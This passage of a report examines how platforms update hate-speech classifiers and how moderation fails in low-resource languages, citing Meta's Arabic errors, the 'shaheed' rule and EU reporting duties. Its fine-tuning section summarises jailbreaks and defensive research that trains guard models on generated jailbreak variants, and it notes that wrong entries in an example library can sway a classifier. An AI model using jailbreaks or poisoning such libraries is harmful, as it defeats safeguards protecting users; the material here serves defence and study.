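The rule about "pigeons" needs exceptions for birds, quotations and criticism, and policy-reading guards have particular trouble with exceptions. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,000 invented conversations, each with three policies. The first policy has about 16 independent rules, and the second adds exceptions and conditions, for a total of about 29. The third has about 33 rules that use fictional concepts defined in the policy. The model has to list every rule the conversation breaks, usually about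 six. The table gives the percentage of completely correct lists.

| Model and method | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Fictional concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |

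When a policy contained exceptions, gpt-oss-safeguard almost never produced a fully correct list of rules after reading the whole policy, but it did much better when it judged one rule at a time. The researchers had already organised the relevant parts of the policy for each of these checks, which probably explains some of the improvement. This measure is also strict, because one mistake makes the whole list wrong. A more lenient measure is the share of all listed rules that only the model or only the answer key listed. For policies with exceptions, checking one rule at a time lowered this share from 52.3% to 13.6%.

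It therefore seems sensible to give the "pigeons" rule and its exceptions a separate check instead of adding them to a long policy. If a word list selects the posts, this adds one check for each post that contains the word.

Even strong models can misapply a simple rule. GPT-5.5, no longer OpenAI's newest model, sometimes reacted to a keyword regardless of who held the view, and treated quoted or negated statements as endorsements. A platform classifier that made the same mistake would flag people who quote a slur to condemn it.

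Someone also has to keep the policy up to date. *RePolicy* (2026), which develops policy-reading safeguards for AI agents, notes that the safeguards' decisions depend on whether the supplied policies are correct and complete.

### Retrieved examples and definitions

Developers can also give a model examples of the new term. Class-RAG, which Chen and colleagues developed at Meta to check requests to generative AI systems, keeps a library of safe and unsafe examples. For each new request, software finds the two most similar examples of each kind and adds them, with their labels and short explanations, to the prompt of a language model, which then classifies the request.

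To add the new slur, developers would put hateful posts about "pigeons" in the unsafe part of the library and complaints about real birds in the safe part. The detector should then retrieve examples of both meanings when a new post contains the word.

Chen and colleagues tested this kind of update on a dataset their classifier handled poorly, a mix of unsafe image requests and ordinary photo captions. Adding 1,691 examples to the library raised average precision from 0.229 to 0.791 without retraining. A smaller library of 212 new examples produced about 60% of the gain in a test that included misspelled and otherwise altered text. But the new examples came from the same sources as the test texts, and telling image requests from captions is probably easier than separating two meanings of one word.

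The examples changed the model's answers to unsafe far more easily than to safe. When the researchers reversed every label in the library, the model changed its answer from safe to unsafe for 99% of the safe requests, but from unsafe to safe for only 12% of the unsafe ones. They attribute this to the safety training of Llama 3, the underlying model. For "pigeons", this suggests that examples of the slur could easily cause false alarms and that examples about birds might do little to prevent them. A few wrong entries could also do a lot of damage, so a platform should restrict who can add to the library.

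Class-RAG's search model and test data are in English, and Chen and colleagues leave multilingual tests to future work. If the search model represents Hausa poorly, it may return four irrelevant examples for a Hausa post.

A library can also hold definitions. Software could look for listed terms in each post and add their meanings to the prompt. This would work even if the post resembled none of the stored examples. Cui and colleagues' Chinese experiment supports this indirectly, since their model caught more toxic sentences when it already had information about the term. The lookup would still miss unlisted spellings, as a word list does.

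### Fine-tuning on a few examples

Fine-tuning changes the model itself. Some early evidence that fine-tuning can work with only a few examples comes from work on jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request so that an AI model answers it despite its safety training. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) started with one observed example of each of six jailbreak methods. They used a language model to write 1,000 variants for each method, then fine-tuned a guard model on these variants and harmless requests.

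The attacks' success rate fell by 99.6% for methods the guard had trained on and by 93.6% for variations it had not. The researchers also had a language model write text-matching patterns from the same examples. These worked well on the original methods but much less well on the variations. Word lists probably have the same problem.

The fine-tuned guard blocked few additional harmless requests. However, the harmless requests used in training and testing came from the same collection, so the guard may block more harmless requests in practice.

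A jailbreak usually disguises a request that a guard would otherwise flag as harmful, whereas a coded term requires the guard to learn a new meaning. If every new training example containing "pigeons" is hateful, the guard may learn to flag the word even when its use is harmless. The training data therefore also needs harmless examples that closely resemble the hateful ones.

The system that Ming and colleagues describe generates such pairs. Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese company, has used it as the main way to update its guard model since April 2026. Staff confirm each new problem and supply at least 30 examples, from which language models write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. For a new category of harm, the harmless half covers the same topic. If the category is gambling, the harmful examples try to enable it, while the harmless ones discourage it or ask for legitimate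 information. For "pigeons", the equivalent would be 2,000 posts that use the word as a slur and 2,000 that discuss birds or the slur itself.

The system also runs the current guard on the new examples and adjusts the training mix to focus on the kind of mistake the guard is making. When Ming and colleagues reversed this adjustment, the updated guard did worse.

An update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the earlier manual process. In two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new problems without staff taking over. This is good evidence that rapid fine-tuning can work in a real product. However, the problems Ming and colleagues studied in detail were jailbreaks, gambling and misinformation, and slurs that also have an innocent everyday meaning may be harder to detect.

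### Forgetting and replay

Training a model on 4,000 new examples can make it worse at what it learned earlier, which researchers call forgetting. The weights that change as the guard learns "pigeons" also help it process other texts, and nothing in the new examples trains it to keep recognising threats in Hausa.

One precaution is to change fewer numbers. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), developers leave a weight matrix W as it is and train a small correction:

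W′ = W + BA

If the weight matrix W is 1,000 by 1,000, it contains a million numbers. If the correction to W is the product of a 1,000 by 8 matrix B and an 8 by 1,000 matrix A, those two matrices contain only 16,000 numbers in total. Developers can also undo the update by removing the correction.

In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to train a small guard model on successive types of jailbreak. The model needed a median of two update steps to reach its best result on a new type. Its F1 score on the kind of prompts it had originally trained on varied by only about 0.4% during the updates, which suggests that it forgot little. After the last update, its median F1 on those prompts was 85%, compared with 80% for Llama Guard, but this doesn't show which model forgot more because they may have started at different levels.

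AdaptiveGuard starts an update when it receives a text that looks unlike its training data. This suits jailbreaks with strange formatting, but a sentence about pigeons in a town looks ordinary even when "pigeons" is a coded term. Analysts or discovery software would have to start the update for such terms.

Replay is another precaution, in which developers mix old examples into the new training data:

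total loss = (1 − λ) × loss on new examples + λ × loss on old examples

The loss measures how wrong the model's answers are, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a change to the model would lower the loss on new examples by 0.10 but raise the loss on old ones by 0.15. With λ = 0, training would favour the change. With λ = 0.5, the total loss would rise by 0.025, so training would avoid it.

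The choice of which old examples to replay matters for languages with little training data. If 1% of the original data is in Hausa, a random sample of 4,000 old examples will include only about 40 in Hausa. As a matter of engineering judgement, it would be safer to replay a fixed minimum from each language.

An experiment by Hoover and colleagues gives some idea of the trade-off, although they mixed two kinds of data from the start instead of replaying one later. The table gives F1 scores for the 4-billion-parameter model on WildGuard, a general safety test, and on custom policies.

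| Training data | General safety | Custom policies |
|---|---|---|
| Safety data only | 79.6 | 33.3 |
| Custom policies only | 68.0 | 75.4 |
| Equal mix | 77.2 | 66.7 |
| Equal mix, twice as many examples in the first training stage | 74.5 | 71.8 |

Mixing the training data preserved most of the model's performance on both tasks, but it scored lower on each than a model trained only for that task. Developers who replay old examples should similarly expect some loss on both old and new examples, and need to measure it.

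Full retraining on old and new data together avoids a separate round of training on the new term and lets developers correct old labels, but it is slow. Before Sangfor automated its updates, its team could handle only three or four new problems a month. More training also does not always help, as repeated rounds of adversarial training in *Hatevolution* showed.

### Releasing the update

An update that catches a new slur may make the detector worse on other material. The fine-tuning experiments support testing each new version on both old and new material. The rest of the release procedure described here is mostly engineering judgement drawn from ordinary software practice.

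Developers can begin with regression tests, which run the old and new versions of the detector on the same posts in every language. Suppose the test includes 400 hateful Hausa posts, of which the old version catches 280 and the new one 272. The old version catches 20 posts that the new one misses, and the new one catches 12 that the old one misses. If the versions were equally good, chance would typically produce a difference of about √(20 + 12), or roughly 6, so a difference of 8 is weak evidence of a decline. With four times as many posts and the same proportions, the difference would be 32 and the typical chance difference about 11, which would be much stronger evidence.

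A release rule could block any update that clearly lowers recall or raises false alarms in one language, even if the average over all languages improves. If the test is too small to give a clear result, people who know the language can read the posts on which the two versions disagree. In the Hausa example, there are only 32 such posts. The tests should also cover both meanings of "pigeons", quotations of the slur, and older coded terms that the classifier already recognises.

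The next step is a trial run in which the new version scores live posts but does not act on them. Suppose that in one week it flags 3,000 posts that the old version passed. Reviewers label a random 300 of them and find that 60 are hateful. The update would catch about 600 more hateful posts a week and wrongly flag about 2,400 harmless ones. This may be acceptable if flagged posts go to a reviewer, but probably not if software deletes them. Reviewers should also sample the posts that only the old version flags, to find hate that the new version misses.

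Retraining can shift a model's scores, so developers need to set the thresholds again. After fine-tuning, Peng and colleagues did this to keep the refusal rate unchanged. Otherwise, a guard might seem to have improved only because it flagged more of everything.

A single model can use a different threshold for each language. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, describe a guard model that accepts a new threshold with every request. It calculates the probability that a text is unsafe from its raw scores for the words "unsafe" (u) and "safe" (s):

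p = eᵘ / (eᵘ + eˢ)

If u is 1 and s is 1.5, p is about 0.38, which is high enough to flag the text at a threshold of 0.3 but not at 0.5. Wang and Li designed this for customers with different rules, but a platform could use it to apply the threshold that worked best for each language in the trial run.

The developers can then release the new version to a small share of users and expand it gradually. They should decide in advance what would make them return to the old version, such as a doubling of false alarms in any language. To roll back quickly, they need to keep the old model together with its policy, example library, word list and thresholds, because restoring the old model with the new thresholds would create an untested combination. A record of which version made each decision also lets the platform find and recheck posts that a faulty update removed.

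Each coded term needs a record of its meaning, language, community and supporting evidence, and a review date, perhaps three months later. If only 2 of the last 200 posts flagged because of "pigeons" used the word as a slur, the platform should probably narrow the rule or remove it. Ali and colleagues do not remove older words from their list but leave this to future work.

Removing a term from a word list, policy or library takes minutes. A fine-tuned model has no entry to delete, so developers would have to withdraw the whole correction or train the model again with more examples of harmless use. It therefore makes sense to start by adding "pigeons" to a word list and to the policy or library, and to train the model on it only if the slur is still common when those entries are first reviewed.

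## Wrongful removals, human reviewers and public accountability

A classifier that is weak in some language tends to miss extremist posts and also flag lawful ones, because it gives the two similar scores. Moving the threshold for flagging posts reduces one kind of mistake only by increasing the other. Suppose a company wants to catch 80% of terrorist propaganda. In English, it might have to flag 1% of ordinary posts about the same conflicts. In a dialect the classifier handles badly, it might have to flag 10%. If the company held false alarms in that dialect at 1%, it might catch only 30% of the propaganda.

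The lawful posts most at risk of wrongful removal share vocabulary with extremist ones. They include news reports about attacks, posts that quote a slur to condemn it, posts that use religious terms extremists also use, and posts in which members of a targeted group use a slur the group has reclaimed. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) describes a user who repeatedly reported harassment. The platform left the harassment up but took down the screenshots of it that the user posted.

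The best-known figure for wrongful removals comes from EFF, a US digital rights group, which cites internal Meta documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked in 2021. EFF says Meta's algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time. This presumably means that 77% of the Arabic posts they deleted were nonviolent, a precision of 23%. Low precision is common when harmful posts are rare, but it does much more damage when software deletes flagged posts than when it sends them to a reviewer.

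### Arabic and Hebrew in May 2021

In May 2021, Israeli police clashed with Palestinian protesters in East Jerusalem, Hamas fired rockets at Israel, and Israel bombed Gaza. Civil society groups complained to Meta about restrictions on Palestinian speech and about a rise in antisemitic content. The Oversight Board, a body that Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, called for an independent examination of whether Meta had moderated Arabic and Hebrew content without bias. Meta commissioned the consultancy BSR to carry it out. BSR interviewed staff and affected people, analysed internal data and examined individual cases, and published its findings in September 2022.

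BSR found that Meta had wrongly removed content and missed violations in both Arabic and Hebrew. Meta wrongly removed more Arabic content per user and appeared to miss more violating content in Hebrew. It had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, and it had lost Hebrew-speaking employees and contractors in the weeks before the crisis.

The Arabic classifier may have been especially inaccurate in Palestinian Arabic, which is less common than some other dialects. BSR also suspected that Meta sent posts to reviewers who didn't know the dialect, and the classifier would have been trained on their mistakes. Hebrew reviewers were much more likely to understand the posts they reviewed, because Hebrew is more standardised and most of its speakers live in Israel. BSR presented these as possible causes for Meta to investigate.

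Some of the unequal treatment came from Meta's rules. Meta bans some kinds of speech about organisations on a list that draws partly on US terrorist designations. Hamas is on that list but was also the government of Gaza, and in 2021 the rules had no exception for praising a listed group's work as a government. Palestinians were therefore more likely to break the rules when they discussed local politics. The penalties were heavy, and after a wrongful removal they stayed on the account unless the user appealed.

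One of the most visible mistakes began when an outsourced worker, copying terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al-Aqsa Brigade, added #AlAqsa to a blocklist. Meta then hid the hashtag from search results, although many people were using it for the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites. A second person checking the entry might have prevented this, but a better language model wouldn't have.

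Meta was also short of reviewers. Cases rose to as much as ten times the usual number on peak days, and staff told BSR that there weren't enough Arabic and Hebrew speakers to handle them. Meta's *Due Diligence on Israel and Palestine* says BSR praised the company for quickly setting up a special operations centre with native speakers of both languages. Such a team can help with urgent cases but can't replace thousands of hours of ordinary review.

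BSR couldn't say how many posts Meta should have removed, because nobody had measured how common violations were among users in Israel and Palestine. Its per-user comparison also doesn't account for how much each group posted. If Arabic speakers posted three times as much about the conflict, an equally accurate classifier would wrongly remove about three times as many of their posts. BSR's results are therefore good evidence that Arabic speakers lost more lawful posts, but they don't measure how much less accurate the Arabic system was.

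BSR found unintentional bias but no evidence that Meta intended to favour either side. Its 21 recommendations included sending Arabic posts to reviewers by dialect, considering a separate classifier for particular dialects, finishing a working Hebrew classifier, and having Meta employees approve new blocklist entries.

### The rule on "shaheed"

The Arabic word "shaheed", which other languages have borrowed, is usually translated as "martyr", but people also use it for victims of accidents, natural disasters and wars, and as a personal name. For years, Meta removed posts that used the word to refer to anyone on its list of dangerous individuals, because it treated this as praise. The Oversight Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”*, published in March 2024, reports Meta's estimate that the word probably led to more removals than any other word or phrase on its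 platforms.

Suppose a newspaper reports that the family of a dead Hamas commander called him a shaheed. Meta normally allows people to report on listed individuals, discuss them neutrally or condemn them, but it didn't apply these exceptions to "shaheed". A classifier that followed the rule perfectly would have removed the newspaper's post, so better training data or a newer model can't fix that kind of wrongful removal.

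Meta knew about the problem. It began reviewing the rule in 2020, couldn't agree on a replacement, and asked the Board for advice in February 2023. The Board recommended removing such a post only if it broke another rule or contained one of three signals of violence:

- a picture of a weapon
- a statement about using or carrying a weapon, or a call to do so
- a reference to an event on Meta's list, such as a terrorist attack

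The exceptions for reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation would still apply. A post announcing a listed man's funeral would normally stay up, but the same words over a picture of him with a rifle could come down.

CyberWell, a non-profit that presses platforms to enforce their rules against antisemitism, objects in *Shaheed* that the change would let prohibited content stay online. The objection has some merit, because a post can glorify an attacker without showing a weapon or naming an attack. Under the Board's proposal, Meta would still remove clear glorification, but someone would have to recognise it from context.

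Meta tested the proposal on real posts from several markets to see whether three signals were enough, instead of the six it had originally suggested. In a July 2024 update to its *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)*, the company said the three signals captured the most potentially harmful content without restricting speech disproportionately, and it committed to the change in full. It gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much glorification the new rule would miss.

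The Board also asked Meta to publish performance data on its classifiers for this policy that people could compare across languages or regions. Meta explained how it audits decisions but declined to publish the results by language, citing "a number of limitations".

### Arabic moderation since then

When Meta changed its automatic filters in January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced that they would concentrate on illegal and severe violations and "require much higher confidence before taking down content" (quoted in Kayyali, 2025, *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*). Higher confidence should reduce wrongful removals, but Meta's software still screens for terrorism as a severe violation, so it could still wrongly remove Arabic posts that mention armed groups.

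Complaints have continued. Users in North Africa told Elswah and colleagues that platforms often restricted posts about the war in Gaza in 2024. In July 2026, EFF reported that researchers in the region still consider moderation overzealous and that ways to challenge a decision have nearly collapsed. Clio and the Contemporary's *From Counterterrorism to Content Moderation* (2026) cites research led by Fabio Cristiano of Utrecht University, who describes Meta's policies as so broad that they often catch legitimate speech. Without accuracy figures for Arabic, these accounts do not show whether the error rate has risen or fallen since 2021.

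### Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua

Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur work for the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US non-profit. Over 18 months, their team surveyed 562 frequent social media users in ten countries and interviewed 69 people, including moderators, company staff and digital rights experts. They also held focus groups with 25 North African users and creators, and roundtables with 39 language technology specialists. The table gives the percentage of survey respondents in each group.

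| Language | Countries | Worried about hate speech | Had posts removed or restricted | Worried about removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiswahili | Kenya, Tanzania | 76 | 22 | 50 |
| Maghrebi Arabic | Algeria, Morocco, Tunisia | 77 | 41 | 62 |
| Quechua | Bolivia, Ecuador, Peru | 77 | 42 | 69 |
| Tamil | India, Sri Lanka | 82 | 58 | 78 |

Many respondents worried about both hate speech and removals. The figures for removed or restricted posts don't measure wrongful removal, because some of the posts may have broken the rules. Quechua speakers often post in Spanish too, so their figure may partly reflect moderation of their Spanish posts. Local partner organisations distributed the survey, and some of them campaign on digital rights. People with a grievance may also have been more likely to answer it.

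Meta, X and YouTube mostly apply the same moderation rules everywhere, which is one of three approaches that companies take. This is simpler for reviewers and gives governments less room to demand local changes, but the rules can leave out harms that their writers didn't think of. Tamil users said that platforms failed to act on caste-based harassment because American-based policies didn't list caste as a protected characteristic.

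TikTok and some other companies adapt certain rules to a region or country. TikTok allowed Kenyan creators to post about khat, a plant that people chew as a stimulant, but removed such videos if they were posted in Tanzania. It would remove a video of a woman in short sleeves posted in a Gulf country but allow the same video if it was posted in Tunisia. Local rules can suppress people who challenge local customs. They are also hard to apply consistently, since moderators said they often forgot which version applied where.

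JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, assigns moderators to content from their own country and relies much less on automation. Elswah and colleagues found this promising, but the platform has only about three million users, and it is unclear whether the method would work for a service with billions.

### Reviewers who don't know the language

The larger platforms often assigned reviewers who spoke one variety of a language to posts in all its varieties. A Tunisian might review posts from the Gulf. Kenyans handled most Kiswahili content, including posts from Tanzania, partly because outsourcing companies wanted to avoid arranging visas. Tamil posts sometimes reached reviewers in machine-translated English, with no indication of the original language.

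Former Quechua moderators said that harmful posts stayed up because the insults had no equivalent in the Spanish-language policies they had to apply. One company translated Quechua posts into Spanish for review. This surprised language specialists, who didn't think the translation technology was ready.

Moderators told the CDT team that they had to review 700 to 1,000 items a day. In an eight-hour shift with an hour's break, that leaves 25 to 36 seconds for each. Training typically lasted two weeks and ended with a dialect test that moderators described as easy to pass. Many had little psychological support, and vendors judged them on speed. These conditions make it harder to investigate an unfamiliar phrase, even for someone who knows the language well.

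Chamisa (2026), in *Africa has 2,000 languages. AI content moderation knows fewer than 20*, recounts how Bereket Tsegay, an Amharic speaker, reviewed videos at TikTok's hub in Kenya. His queue included videos in Luo, Kikuyu and Dinka, which he didn't understand. He took a video down if many people had reported it, and usually left it up if nothing looked wrong and nobody had reported it.

Elswah and colleagues found that users in North Africa and East Africa organise large groups to report the same post or account, sometimes because ordinary reports of hate speech have failed and sometimes to silence an opponent. A reviewer who can't understand the post has no good way to tell these cases apart, which leaves lawful posts vulnerable to organised complaints.

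TikTok removed more than 450,000 videos from Kenya in the first quarter of 2025 and 592,000 in the second, according to figures Chamisa cites. These totals don't separate mistaken removals from correct ones. TikTok declined to say which African languages its AI moderation covers. Chamisa, who sells moderation technology, infers from a study of general language models that more than 98% of African languages are essentially invisible to moderation systems. The inference goes further than the evidence, because the study didn't test the platforms' own systems. Tsegay's account does show, however, that human review didn't make up for gaps in language coverage.

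Users also change their behaviour to avoid wrongful removal. Tamil speakers add spaces or asterisks to words, and North Africans use a watermelon emoji for Palestine or post random material alongside political content. Some Quechua speakers post in Quechua what they expect a platform to remove in Spanish. Extremists can use the same gap in moderation, as the Amharic comments on TikTok showed.

### Trusted reporters and shared databases

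Local organisations can supply knowledge that a platform's reviewers lack. In North Africa and East Africa, they pass users' complaints about harmful posts and wrongful removals directly to contacts at the companies. This works less well when companies lay off the staff who answer. Advocates told the CDT team that replies were often slow or never came. Many countries have no such organisations.

EU law gives some expert organisations the status of trusted flaggers, whose reports platforms must prioritise. In an exercise described in INACH's *ME 2026* (2026), monitors working with the European Commission analysed over 2,000 reports of hate speech made either as ordinary users or as trusted flaggers. According to Szczepanski's *Online Hate Moderation* (2026), companies removed 60.6% of the reported content across all platforms in 2025, compared with about 64% in 2022. TikTok and Facebook removed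 more of the content reported by ordinary users than YouTube and Instagram did.

A removal rate of this kind depends on the monitors' judgement of what was hateful. It also doesn't measure wrongful removals of other posts, so a platform that deleted everything anyone reported would score 100%.

GCN's *Social media platforms fail to remove 70% of hate speech content* can't show what share of all reported hate speech platforms remove, although it appears to contradict the INACH result. Its sample comes from Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes between users and platforms. The centre examined 1,400 reported posts that platforms had already decided to leave up.

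Matching an image or video against a shared database doesn't require anyone to understand its language, so a database like GIFCT's can help a small company block a known Islamic State video in Bengali without employing a Bengali speaker. A shared database can also spread a mistake. In a hypothetical example from the training company Wray Castle, someone wrongly adds a protest cartoon as terrorist imagery, and several platforms then remove it. A platform can prevent this by having someone check matches before software deletes them.

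Language models could spread mistakes in a similar way. *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, by the European civil society organisation ECNL, argues that most platforms adapt a few existing models instead of building their own, so choices in training one model affect moderation on many platforms. If such a model misclassifies a Hausa phrase, a user who moves to another platform may encounter the same error. ECNL suggests community-led models as an alternative and reports that they perform comparably in tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis. This is encouraging but doesn't establish that they can moderate extremist content.

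### Accuracy figures under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to publish some of the figures that Meta declined to give the Oversight Board. Under Article 42, they must report twice a year on the people who moderate content in each official language, including their qualifications and language skills. They must also give indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is in each language.

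Staff numbers alone are hard to interpret. Moderators in East Africa told the CDT team that they reviewed English posts from the US, the UK and Canada as well as posts in Kiswahili. If European reviewers divide their time similarly, a headcount for each language will overstate the attention each one gets. Readers also need the number of posts per language, and they can't assume that a reviewer knows every dialect.

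Accuracy figures depend on how a company finds its mistakes. Suppose software wrongly removes 300 of 1,000 posts in each of two languages. Half of the affected users appeal and get their posts back in one language, but only 10% do in the other. A company that counted successful appeals as its errors would report an error rate of 15% for the first language and 3% for the second, when the true rate in both is 30%. Users who can't read the notice or the rules are probably less likely to appeal, so moderation could appear more accurate in the language with worse support. Having speakers of each language check a random sample of decisions would avoid this problem.

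The duty to report accuracy figures covers the EU's 24 official languages, including small ones such as Irish and Maltese. It doesn't cover Arabic, Hebrew, Kurdish, Bengali, Urdu, Amharic or Hausa, even when people in the EU post in them. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency found that moderation of terrorist content can disproportionately affect Muslims and Arabic speakers, while far-right content often receives less scrutiny. Europeans therefore have stronger reasons to want accuracy figures for Arabic than for most languages.

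### The debate over language models in moderation

In October 2026, the Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) opened a public consultation to prepare guidance for the whole industry. The Board asked for evidence on six subjects:

- how moderation by language models compares with existing classifiers and human reviewers
- how to decide which posts go to people
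- how to use context without adding bias or invented facts
- how well the models handle low-resource languages, images, video and audio
- what to tell users, and how to handle their appeals
- how to test and audit the systems

Meta (2026) argues for broader automation because the new systems can increase capacity in any language as needed and spare people from repeatedly viewing graphic material. In early tests, the systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta plans to deploy them where they consistently outperform its current methods and to rely less on outside contractors. People would still handle the most serious decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

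These arguments are strongest where existing review is poor. For a Dinka video, the realistic alternative to a language model may be a reviewer in Tsegay's position, and even a mediocre model could be an improvement. But results for sexual solicitation don't show that the systems can recognise glorification of violence in Palestinian Arabic. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, welcomed the possible benefits but urged Meta to publish test results for different cultures and conflict zones.

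Advocates of more human review point to the errors that automation already makes. EFF wants software to flag and prioritise posts while people interpret context, and it wants human moderators to decide appeals promptly. It also calls for regular audits that pay special attention to low-resource languages and conflict zones. People can't read every post, and reviewing even the flagged ones can be costly. Human review helps only if the reviewer knows the dialect and has time to think, so keeping the present arrangements would preserve many of the failures moderators described to the CDT team.

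Unlike EFF, CyberWell (2026) emphasizes stronger enforcement in its submission to the consultation, and is more concerned about hateful posts that platforms miss. It warns that coded language, jokes and disclaimers can make such posts look harmless, and that platforms also need to check comments, usernames and audio. It expects language models to help handle the volume of content and free people for harder cases.

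Zuckerberg's changes of January 2025 reflect an argument for removing fewer posts. If software acts only on severe violations, and only with very high confidence, fewer people lose lawful posts, but more harmful posts stay up until someone reports them. The Oversight Board objected to the substance of the changes. It also criticised Meta for announcing them "hastily" and without saying what human rights checks it had done, as the Washington Examiner's *Meta oversight board wants company to address ‘human rights impact’* reports.

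A higher threshold can also affect some languages much more than others. Suppose it lowers the share of terrorist propaganda that the classifier catches from 80% to 70% in English, but from 40% to 5% in Hausa, where it seldom gives any post a high score. Wrongful removals would fall in both languages, but Hausa speakers would lose nearly all automatic protection. A company could reduce this loss by sending uncertain Hausa posts to reviewers who speak the language, but this would be difficult if it had just ended their contracts.

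The Oversight Board has early, confidential access to Meta's new system and plans to use what it learns in its guidance. That may give it better evidence than outside researchers have had. But if the underlying figures stay confidential, speakers of Arabic, Tamil or Hausa still won't be able to check how well the system works in their language.
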